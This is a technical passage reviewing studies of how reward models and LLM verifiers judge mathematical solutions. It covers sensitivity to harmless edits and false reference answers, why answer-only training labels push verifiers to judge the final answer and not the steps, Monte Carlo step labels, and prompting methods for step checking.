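Editing also changes a solution's length and style, which can affect some verifiers' judgments. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on process reward models using edits meant to leave a solution's correctness unchanged. They added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

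They used 4,687 solutions, and a language model had deliberately corrupted about half of them. The table gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% after each edit.

| Process reward model | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
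| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |

A fifth model, RLHFlow-PRM-8B, hardly reacted, but its scores had little to do with correctness in the first place (a correlation of 0.10).

Simple arithmetic explains how restatements can raise a score. If a model scores a solution by averaging its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the average by

m/(k + m) × (mean score of the added steps − mean score of the original steps)

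Suppose six steps average 0.70 because one of them is false. Adding four harmless restatements that score 0.95 raises the average by 4/10 × 0.25 = 0.10, even though the false step is still there. If the verifier used the lowest step score instead, adding good steps could not raise the overall score unless it also changed the scores of the existing steps.

Scores can also become less informative without rising. Restatements slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score and cut the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.25. Neutral filler lowered that correlation by only 0.01, so length alone does not explain the drop.

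Some of the reordering effect is justified. Three annotators read 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, mostly because a step had moved ahead of something it depended on. The project removed the solutions they flagged, but they read only a sample, so some of the remaining reordered solutions were probably invalid too and deserved lower scores.

These results show that a verifier's score can change a lot when an edit introduces no error. They don't show whether the models reject flawed solutions that reach the right answer, because Shihab and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers, and every corrupted solution that passed their manual review had a wrong answer.

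A tester should therefore compare the flawed version with a harmlessly edited copy of the sound version, made by the same editor and changed by a similar amount. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a verifier accepts 0.95 of the original solutions, 0.90 of those with a harmless edit and 0.85 of those with a planted flaw. Editing then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.10 drop, and the flaw for the other 0.05. A person should also check that the two kinds of edit read alike. Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 corrupted solutions and found that 98% had kept the original's tone and formatting.

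A test that deletes a necessary step needs the same control, because deletion shortens the solution. The sound solution in the pair should lose an unnecessary step of the same length.

### Removing the question or part of the solution

A verifier can't solve a problem it hasn't seen, so Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models by removing the question, replacing it with one from another solution, or changing its numbers at random. In other runs they kept the question and deleted the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

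Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Changing the question's numbers also had a large effect, particularly on GSM8K. The researchers then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table shows the average accuracy of the selected solutions across four problem sets for two of the reward models. The Skywork model selected from 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama model selected from 8 by a 1-billion-parameter general model.

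| Input to the reward model | Skywork process reward model, 1.5B | Llama outcome reward model, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 24.0% |

The Skywork figures best fit the claim that the question hardly matters, but selection gained only 2.1 points in that experiment, so a loss of 0.4 points is too small to interpret. The Llama model gives a clearer result. Without the question, it lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points that selection had gained.

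That gain can't come only from solving the question. The model may still have recovered part of the question from the solution, since derivations usually repeat the numbers they start from. It may also have judged whether the steps were consistent with each other, or whether the text looked like a good solution.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence, not the quality of the reasoning. The experiment with the wrong question can't show which of the two they assess. A perfect step checker would find that none of the candidate solutions addressed the question, so it would have no basis for choosing one and would do about as well as no selection. The Llama model did about that well, with 24.0% against 24.8% for no selection.

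The bare-answer result is just as hard to interpret. A pure solve-and-compare verifier needs only the problem and the final answer, so deleting the steps shouldn't change its verdict. The large changes in score are evidence against that procedure, but a reward model trained on full solutions may also score a bare answer differently because it looks nothing like the training data. None of these runs compared sound and flawed derivations with the same answer, so they can't replace a test that does.

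### Supplying a false reference answer

The version with sound steps and a wrong answer is also flawed, because the wrong answer is itself a bad last step. In the circle example, 6π doesn't follow from π × 2². A verifier might reject the solution because it checked that line or because it only compared the answer with the correct area, 4π. Any wrong answer creates this problem, since sound steps don't lead to one.

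The control leaves the solution untouched and changes the reference answer in the prompt. Answer matching accepts a flawed solution if the reference repeats its wrong answer, and rejects a sound solution if the reference differs from its answer. A step checker should still reject the flawed solution and accept the sound one. A verifier that ignores the reference, solves the problem correctly itself and compares answers would give the same verdicts as the step checker, so this test detects dependence on the reference but not this other way of judging by the answer.

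Yeadon and colleagues ran both cases with seven of their eight models. They told the models that the reference was known to be correct but warned that a right answer could follow a false step. For 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers, they supplied each solution's own answer as the reference. The models then reported an error 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference.

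Yeadon and colleagues found that stronger models were also affected. Without a reference, Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84%. With the matching false reference, they flagged 19% and 27%.

The models even passed solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a model without a reference had identified the first false step, as labeled by the researchers. The same models passed only 2 of these solutions as error-free when given the true reference, but 98 (55%) when given the matching false one.

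When the false reference for 50 sound solutions was a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, reports of an error rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a step in the middle of the derivation instead of the conclusion. This is a problem for any test that relies on stated reasons, because a model told that the answer is wrong will often name an error that isn't there.

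Some of this dependence is reasonable, because a trustworthy reference that contradicts the solution is good evidence of an error somewhere, and the models had been told to trust it. But the reference doesn't help detect a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. On the 24 natural cases, supplying the true reference changed the detection rate by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3).

A verifier may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models factual questions, candidate answers and reference answers, and told them to grade against the reference. They then replaced each reference with a different name or term. On science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6%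 to 95.3%. The worst failures occurred when models rejected candidate answers that matched the false reference.

These models compared the candidate with their own answer, although they were instructed to do answer matching. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the model's own wrong answer.

The two studies seem to conflict, since the physics verifiers followed false references and the factual graders often didn't. The difference may come mainly from how plausible the references were. Llama-3.3-70B's loss on science questions shrank from 59.8 points to 13.2 when a plausible wrong answer replaced a random one, and the false references in the physics study were answers that strong models had given. Another possible explanation is that the physics questions were too hard for the models to have firm answers of their own, but this fits poorly with the 98 cases in which a model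 passed an error it had previously located.

An influence can shift a verifier's scores without replacing its other evidence. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. In one condition, they gave the models a false worked solution. The models' marks moved further from those of human markers, but the models still ranked the answers in much the same order, so a tester who looked only at rankings would have missed the effect.

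### Hiding the final answer

The tester can also hide the answer. A step checker should reject a derivation that contains a false formula whether or not it can see the answer. If a verifier rejects the derivation when the answer is hidden but accepts it when the right answer is shown, the answer has influenced the verdict.

Masking the last line rarely hides the answer, because the line before it often reveals it. Yeadon and colleagues showed models each solution one step at a time, with all later steps hidden. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.614, against 0.637 when the models saw the whole solution. The models identified the exact first error in 20% of flawed solutions, down from 26%.

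The drop would be expected if the models had been using the conclusion, but the procedure also changed several other things. The models judged every step separately, and one false alarm flagged the whole solution, so longer solutions had more chances to be wrongly flagged. Hiding later steps also removed context that might have exposed an earlier error. A cleaner comparison would cut the derivation just before the answer becomes obvious, ask for one verdict on everything up to that point, then restore the rest and ask for a verdict on the same part. The sound version should go through the same procedure, since a verifier may reject any solution that looks unfinished.

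### Problems the verifier cannot solve

The contrast is most informative on problems that the verifier gets wrong when it solves them alone. On these problems, solve-and-compare should reject nearly every solution with the right answer, so a clearly positive contrast must come from something else.

A contrast near zero is harder to interpret here. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that judging reasoning usually takes more ability than judging its answer, so a model that can't judge the answer correctly is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably. Uesato and colleagues suspected the opposite for grade-school problems.

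A verifier has to confirm every step to accept a sound derivation, but it needs to recognise only one error to reject a flawed one. It may know that 2πr is not the area of a circle even if it can't follow the rest of the problem. Difficulty alone should therefore lead a careful verifier to reject too many sound solutions, not to approve a formula it could have recognised as false.

Before the test, the tester can ask the verifier for the rule itself, such as the formula for the area of a circle or the definition of the hydraulic radius, without showing it a candidate solution. If the verifier reliably gives the right rule but then approves a solution that uses the wrong one, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the approval.

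## Why training and selection produce verifiers that predict the answer

Many trained verifiers learn from labels that record only whether the final answer was right. These labels mark a solution correct even if it uses 2πr for the area of a circle of radius 2, because the result, 4π, is the right area. Training therefore rewards a verifier for approving this solution, and the verifier may do so even if it can identify the formula as wrong.

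### What answer labels reward

An outcome reward model gives each solution a score s between 0 and 1. The usual training penalty is −ln s if the answer is right and −ln(1 − s) if it is wrong. Suppose the model can't tell the solutions in some group apart, and a share p of them have right answers. Its average penalty on the group is

−p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The expected loss is lowest when the score s equals p, the probability that the answer is right. On the radius-2 solution, the loss is 2.30 for a score of 0.1 and 0.11 for a score of 0.9, so training pushes the score up.

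The derivation still matters, but only as evidence about the answer. Imagine a verifier that spots every flaw. Let q be the probability that it gives to the answer being right before it takes flaws into account, and let f be the share of right-answer solutions with flawed derivations. Solutions with wrong answers always contain a flaw, so Bayes' rule gives the best score for a flawed solution:

s = qf / (qf + 1 − q)

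The table applies this formula, assuming that f doesn't depend on how confident the verifier is.

| Verifier's confidence in the answer (q) | Best score if 10% of right answers have flawed derivations | Best score if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% |

If a verifier can't otherwise tell whether the answer is right, and flaws rarely lead to right answers, its best score for a flawed solution is 9%, so it behaves like a step checker. If it gives the answer a 99% chance of being right before accounting for the flaw, its best score for the same derivation is 91%, even though it detects the same flaw. As a verifier gets better at solving problems, answer labels therefore do less to make it reject flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

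Reinforcement learning on answer labels has the same effect. Suppose a verdict gets a reward of 1 when it matches the label and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it gets an average reward of p and rejecting it gets 1 − p. The best policy is therefore to accept whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way. Each model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a program labelled the solutions by comparing their answers with reference answers, and the model learned to predict the labels. Every batch had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a fifth of the right answers had flawed derivations, a perfect step checker would match the labels on 90% of the batch, and a perfect judge of answers would match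 them on 100%.

The training method compares eight judgements of the same solution and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose six judgements accept the radius-2 solution and earn a reward of 1, while two reject it because of the false formula and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The method subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each acceptance counts as +0.58 and each rejection as −1.73. Training then makes the two correct criticisms less likely.

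The models may not have had much of a derivation to check, because the judging prompt contains only the problem and the final prediction, which the paper's notation separates from the reasoning trace. But the paper also calls the prediction a "candidate solution", so it may include some working.

The table shows how accurately the models judged another model's solutions, and how many problems they solved on average across six benchmarks.

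| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained only to judge answers were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, which is what we would expect if they had learned to judge an answer by solving the problem. Training the 7B model to solve problems also improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did, which fits the same explanation. The smaller models fit it less well, because training to solve left the 1.5B model's judging unchanged and made the 3B model's worse.

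Chen and colleagues instead credit better error detection. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and found that a model trained to judge was more likely to reach the right answer when continuing from them. It could have done so by finding the mistake, or by ignoring the partial solution and starting over.

### When answer labels can produce step checking

The formula describes the score that minimises the penalty, but a real model may not reach it. For example, the outcome reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained in 2022 agreed with human step labels more often than with the answer labels it was trained on.

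Part of this gap comes from timing, because the model predicts after every step whether the solution will reach the right answer. If a six-step solution goes wrong at step 5, its answer label marks all six steps "incorrect", while the human labels mark the first four "correct". During those four steps the model has only correct work to judge, so it predicts success and agrees with the human labels. Timing can't explain the whole gap, though, because the paper reports similar results for the last step alone.

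The paper's selection results are better evidence that the model used the derivation. The system sampled 96 solutions per problem and added up the scores of the solutions that reached each final answer. It chose the answer with the highest total, then the highest-scoring solution with that answer. The candidates in this last step all have the same answer, so a verifier that judged only answers would have no basis for choosing among them.

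When the system picked a random solution with the most common answer, 11.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. When it used the outcome reward model to pick, this fell to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% for a process reward model trained on human labels. Depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between annotators, the 11.4% could be anywhere from 4.8% to 18.0%, and the 4.4% from 0.6% to 8.3%. The outcome reward model also changed which problems the system got right, so the two rates don't cover the same set of problems. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that the outcome reward model's scores depended on the steps.

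The formula helps explain this result. The best score for a flawed solution is low when the verifier can't confidently predict the answer and flaws rarely lead to right answers. For the human step labels, Uesato and colleagues chose problems that their model's majority vote had got wrong, so the reward model probably couldn't predict many of the answers either. Mistakes in grade-school problems also usually lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues expect answer labels to work less well outside mathematics.

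Under these conditions, a model can learn that a formula is wrong from problems where the formula gives a wrong answer. If many training solutions use 2πr for the area of circles with radius 3, 5 or 10, the model will associate that step with wrong answers. It may then give the radius-2 solution a low score too, unless it can recognize 4π as the correct answer.

Current models can now solve grade-school problems, and on olympiad problems flawed derivations often reach the right answer. Outcome training should therefore come closest to teaching step checking on problems that the verifier can't solve but where mistakes usually change the answer.

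### Monte Carlo step labels

A common way to derive step labels from final answers is Monte Carlo estimation. A language model receives the problem and the solution up to a given step, then writes K different continuations. If c of them reach the reference answer, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = c / K

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

Suppose a solution for the radius-3 circle starts with the false formula, and 30% of continuations switch to πr². The soft label will be about 0.3. With eight continuations, the hard label marks the false formula as correct unless all eight fail, so the probability of a wrong label is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. With sixteen, it rises to 99.7%. Extra sampling makes the hard label worse here because the label only records whether any continuation recovers.

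Correct steps can also get bad labels. If a problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight will fail about 66% of the time, and the hard label will mark the step as wrong. Its soft label will average 0.05, far below the false formula's 0.3, so no single cut-off can classify both steps correctly.

At radius 2, continuations reach 4π whether or not they correct the false formula, so both kinds of label will be close to 1.

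Monte Carlo labels thus estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some papers define a process reward model as predicting this chance and others as judging correctness, so a tester can't tell from the name what a model's step scores mean. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) trains a separate model for each quantity, because a step can also be correct without being useful. For example, a step that only restates the problem contains no error but may do little to make a right answer more likely.

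### Comparing sources of step labels

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, trained process reward models on labels from three sources. They labeled the steps of 860,000 solutions in two ways, by Monte Carlo estimation and by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge them. The third source was human labels for 264,000 samples from PRM800K. The table gives each model's average accuracy in choosing among eight solutions and its scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step.

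| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench average | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on the easy GSM8K problems and the worst on the hard Omni-MATH problems. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels located 12% of the errors and accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. Monte Carlo labeling can cause these false rejections because it marks correct steps as wrong when the continuations from them fail.

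The label sources rank in opposite orders on the two averages. The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence by itself, because the three models are within one point of each other and all scored below majority voting (66.2%). The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested the three models only on flawed solutions with right answers.

A stricter hard label doesn't solve the problem. The researchers tried several cut-offs for the number of successful continuations, and requiring only one success gave the best results. Suppose a step needed more than four successes out of eight to pass. The false formula with a 30% recovery rate would pass only 6% of the time, but a correct step from which half the continuations succeed would pass only 36% of the time. Their result suggests that rejecting correct steps did more harm than accepting recoverable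 errors.

Newer work still has this difficulty. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on automatically generated labels and concludes that human step labels remain important for locating errors.

### How best-of-N selection favours answer judges

Developers often choose between verifiers by their best-of-N accuracy, which is the share of problems where the solution the verifier selects has the right answer. This measure gives full credit for selecting a flawed solution if its answer is right.

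Suppose a verifier picks one of several candidate solutions to each of 100 test problems. On 80 problems, at least one candidate is sound. On another 10, the only right answers come from flawed derivations, and on the last 10 every answer is wrong. A perfect judge of answers picks a right answer on 90 problems. A perfect step checker picks a right answer on the first 80 but rejects every candidate on the other 20. If it then picks at random, and a quarter of the candidates in the second group have right answers, it gets 2.5 more problems right on average. The answer judge scores 90 and the step checker 82.5, because the answer judge accepts flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

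Best-of-N accuracy may reveal little about how well a model checks steps. Zhang and colleagues measured best-of-8 accuracy of 68.9% for the outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and 69.3% for the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which both have 72 billion parameters. On ProcessBench, the two models scored 38.9 and 78.3, respectively. In a test with 64 candidates per problem, the outcome reward model was slightly ahead, at 60.5% against 59.2%.

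The researchers also looked at where the lowest step score fell in each solution. This matters because many systems score a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all its step scores. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, the lowest score was on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, that share would be 12.5% for eight-step solutions. The share was much lower for the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models.

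Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimising for best-of-N accuracy has made process reward models more like outcome reward models. The pattern of lowest scores on the last step fits that account, but the training labels could also produce it. Math-Shepherd, for instance, uses Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the chance of reaching a right answer. A step checker could also give the last step its lowest score if it scores whether everything so far is correct, because the chance of an error somewhere grows with each step. Separating these causes would require training models on the same labels and selecting them by different measures.

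The best way to combine step scores is another clue to what the scores measure. The last step's score selected better solutions than the lowest score or the product of the scores when models were trained on Monte Carlo labels, but did worse when they were trained on human or model-judge labels. This makes sense if Monte Carlo training teaches models to predict success, because the prediction at the last step is based on the whole solution. A verifier whose last score works best may therefore be predicting the answer.

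### Repairs to noisy labels

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to make labels derived from answers more accurate. Such a method can raise the average score by fixing the labels of solutions with wrong answers, while still labelling the radius-2 solution as correct.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones. On problems that the model writing the continuations seldom solved, the Monte Carlo labels tended to place the first error too early. They placed it too late when the model corrected a mistake and still reached the right answer. To offset the model's weakness, SCAN divides a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. If 30% of continuations from a step succeed, the step's label is 0.5 when the model solves the whole problem 60% of the time, and 1 when it solves it 30% of the time. SCAN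 uses these softer labels for the two steps before the estimated error, where labels are often slightly misplaced.

The resulting model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for one trained on human labels. The paper describes the 59.1 as a rise from 19.9, which is the score of the original language model when prompted to find errors. The 39-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of the repair, because the baseline wasn't a process reward model trained on unrepaired labels.

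SCAN does not correct the labels of flawed solutions that reach the right answer. If the model usually solves a problem, SCAN labels every step as correct in any solution to it that reaches the right answer. Ding and colleagues chose this because few such solutions contained errors and because it saves computation, since checking a ten-step solution would take 80 continuations. The radius-2 problem is easy, so its flawed solution would enter the training data as an example of sound reasoning.

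In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) repair Monte Carlo labels in two stages. First, they have a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under test. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. Second, they train a process reward model and replace any label that differs from the model's score by more than a set threshold. They repeat the training and replacement, lowering the threshold each time.

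Checking for corrections raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3, and replacing labels raised it to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). The labels were still noisy after the first stage. When the continuations came from the model used to write them for the training data, agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%.

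The repair helped in one of the paper's examples, where a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the model from the final stage gave it 35.8. But the mistake led to a wrong answer, so the example doesn't show whether the repair helps with flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

For the radius-2 solution, a check for corrections will often find none, because a continuation can keep the false formula and still reach 4π. The false step then keeps its high label. The second stage could lower that label if the model had already learned from examples with other circles to give the formula low scores. It could also reinforce the model's existing mistakes, because the model itself produces the replacement labels.

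In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model without step labels. The model estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t. It combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, and training compares that prediction with the answer label.

Using the highest p_t as the prediction turned the process reward model into an outcome reward model. Its estimates for wrong solutions stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. By the last step the model has read the entire solution, so it can predict the answer label there and ignore the earlier steps. This is direct evidence that training on answer labels can produce an answer judge even when the model is designed to score every step.

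To prevent this, Jia and colleagues use an average that weights each estimate in proportion to e^(p_t/α), where α is a constant. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 1, the prediction is 0.52 instead of 0.9. If the answer is wrong, the target is 1, so the model can reduce its penalty by raising the earlier estimates too. Training on solutions that have similar openings but reach the right answer keeps the model from raising early estimates in every solution.

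This method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a model trained on Monte Carlo labels and 29.1 for a rerun of SCAN. SCAN scored 59.1 in its original paper, where it was applied to a different set of solutions, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the data.

When a flawed solution has the right answer, the target for the whole solution is 0, so training lowers the error estimate for every step, including the false formula. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they tested its effect by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled "correct", the ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

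That test is probably easier than the real problem. The training set had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so at 20% replacement only one flawed solution in six had the wrong label. A model that couldn't tell which ones were mislabelled would do best to keep rejecting flawed solutions. In ordinary training data, the mislabelled solutions are the flawed ones that reach the right answer, so a model that recognises right answers can learn to approve exactly those. The paper describes the inserted solutions only as containing errors, not as reaching the right answer.

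The main results of all three papers group together flawed solutions with right answers and those with wrong answers. On ProcessBench's MATH problems, SCAN located 59% of the errors and the model from noise-aware learning located 55%, the two highest shares among these methods. But 84% of the flawed solutions there have wrong answers, so either model could have reached its figure without finding any errors in solutions with right answers.

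The evidence is better for a repair that Zhang and colleagues call consensus filtering. They keep a solution for training only if Monte Carlo estimation and a model judge agree on where the first error is. For the radius-2 solution, Monte Carlo estimation should find no error. If the judge spots the false formula, the two disagree and the filter removes the solution, so the process reward model is no longer trained to approve it but isn't trained to reject it either.

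The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, which used this filter on a larger collection, also did best in the separate test on flawed solutions with right answers, though the extra training data may account for some of that lead. Consensus filtering should still help with these solutions because, unlike in the other repairs, a judge reads the steps of every solution, including those with right answers.

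## Getting a verifier to check the steps

New instructions take almost no effort to test, so they are the first thing to try when a verifier approves flawed derivations. Writing a rubric for each problem takes more preparation, and training with a different reward takes the most.

### A verdict on every step

A user can prompt a verifier to give the number of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench, or to judge every step separately. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two prompts on 23 language models, using a benchmark of 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. More than three quarters of them answer open-ended questions, so a verifier usually has no final answer to match. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake.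 By their labels, 42 solutions are sound and 158 are flawed.

When a verifier labelled every step, the researchers treated the first step it marked wrong as the error it had found. They scored both prompts as ProcessBench does, with the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions the verifier accepted and the share of flawed solutions in which it located the first error. Labelling every step raised this score for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The most capable models tended to gain the most. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling makes a model look more closely at each step, which helps only if the model can judge the steps well. They advise testing both prompts on each verifier.

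The two underlying rates suggest a different explanation. For the every-step prompt, the paper reports only their ordinary and harmonic means, but these are enough to calculate both rates.

| Verifier | Sound solutions accepted: first-error prompt | Sound solutions accepted: every-step prompt | First errors located: first-error prompt | First errors located: every-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
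| GPT-5 | 79% | 86% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 81% | 53% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52% | 90% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81% | 98% | 26% | 24% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88% | 98% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43% | 90% | 10% | 6% |

With the every-step prompt, 19 of the 23 models accepted more of the sound solutions, but only 10 located more of the errors. Gemini's whole gain came from accepting sound solutions it had previously rejected. Asking for "the first incorrect step" may suggest that there is one, and the every-step prompt removes that suggestion. For most models, the prompt seems to change how lenient they are more than how well they find errors. The last two columns are the most relevant for someone whose verifier approves flawed derivations, and there even GPT-5 located only 8 more of the 158 errors.

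Neither prompt worked on the weak models, which approved nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps but flagged only 10% of the wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held in general, and Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning that the general claim was unproven.

Labelling every step can also miss an omitted case, because there is no step to mark wrong. *Hard2Verify*'s annotation guide acknowledges this problem for human readers too. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a system that checks and corrects solutions, with an explicit prompt to look for omissions. On a problem that asked for all integer solutions, the system returned the correct set {1, 2, 3} with that prompt, but also included 4 and 5 without it. The system normally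 stops at the first error and starts correcting. Having it read to the end raised its use from about 154,000 to 227,000 tokens per problem, so checking later steps is worthwhile only if someone will use the verdicts.

### Telling the verifier not to solve the problem

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) is more direct, with a prompt for criticising a solution that includes "Do not solve the problem yourself" and "Do not expose any answer!" Another model uses the criticism to revise the solution, and training rewards the critic when the revised solutions reach the right answer. The second instruction is meant to stop the critic from earning that reward by giving the answer away.

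Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of telling a verifier not to solve the problem. The *RefCritic* ablations change the reward for useful criticism but not the prompt, and the paper's ProcessBench results come from a different prompt that has neither instruction. The closest evidence is from *Variation in Verification*, where the main trends were the same whether the prompt required the verifier to solve the problem first or to grade step by step.

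The effect could well be small, because a model may work out the answer without writing it down. Training also pushed the RefCritic models toward judging answers instead of steps. A critic earned a point when its verdict matched whether the final answer was right, so approving the solution with the radius-2 circle would have earned the point. The reward for useful criticism applied only to solutions with wrong answers.

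The instruction could do harm, because some calculation is a normal part of checking. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview caught the false cosine identity in ProcessBench by trying θ = 30°. A narrower instruction would let the verifier calculate anything it needs to test a step, but forbid it from working out the final answer before judging the steps. Running the same verifier with and without the instruction on matched sound and flawed solutions would measure the instruction's effect.

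A prompt can also leave out the reference answer, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers with and without the reference on two benchmarks, counting a flawed solution as caught only if the verifier identified the right step. On their own benchmark, showing the reference raised the F1 score of their 32-billion-parameter verifier from 74.7 to 79.1. On ProcessBench, it made almost no difference to that verifier and lowered the score of its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from 73.6 to 60.8. These scores do not separate flawed solutions with right answers from those with wrong answers. For flawed solutions with right answers, the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues found no benefit from showing the true reference, so it is safer to check the answer separately and keep the reference out of the step check.

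### Smaller pieces and repeated checks

A verifier that sees only part of a solution is less able to judge it by its final answer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a language model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules it cites are correct. In one olympiad proof, an early lemma established that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later module cited the lemma as if it showed that all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign. The model rejected that module because the lemma was too weak to support the claim.

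On the *Hard2Verify* problems, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs, whether it checked the proof module by module or as a whole. It raised fewer false objections when it checked module by module. On research papers, which are longer, checking module by module also found more of the known errors.

Even when reasoning is split into modules, a checker can still judge each module by its conclusion. If a module concludes that a circle of radius 2 has an area of 4π, the checker may approve the steps before it because the conclusion is true, even if they use the wrong formula, 2πr, which happens to give the right area when the radius is 2. Putting the general formula in its own module would help, because the conclusion would then be "the area of a circle is 2πr", which is false.

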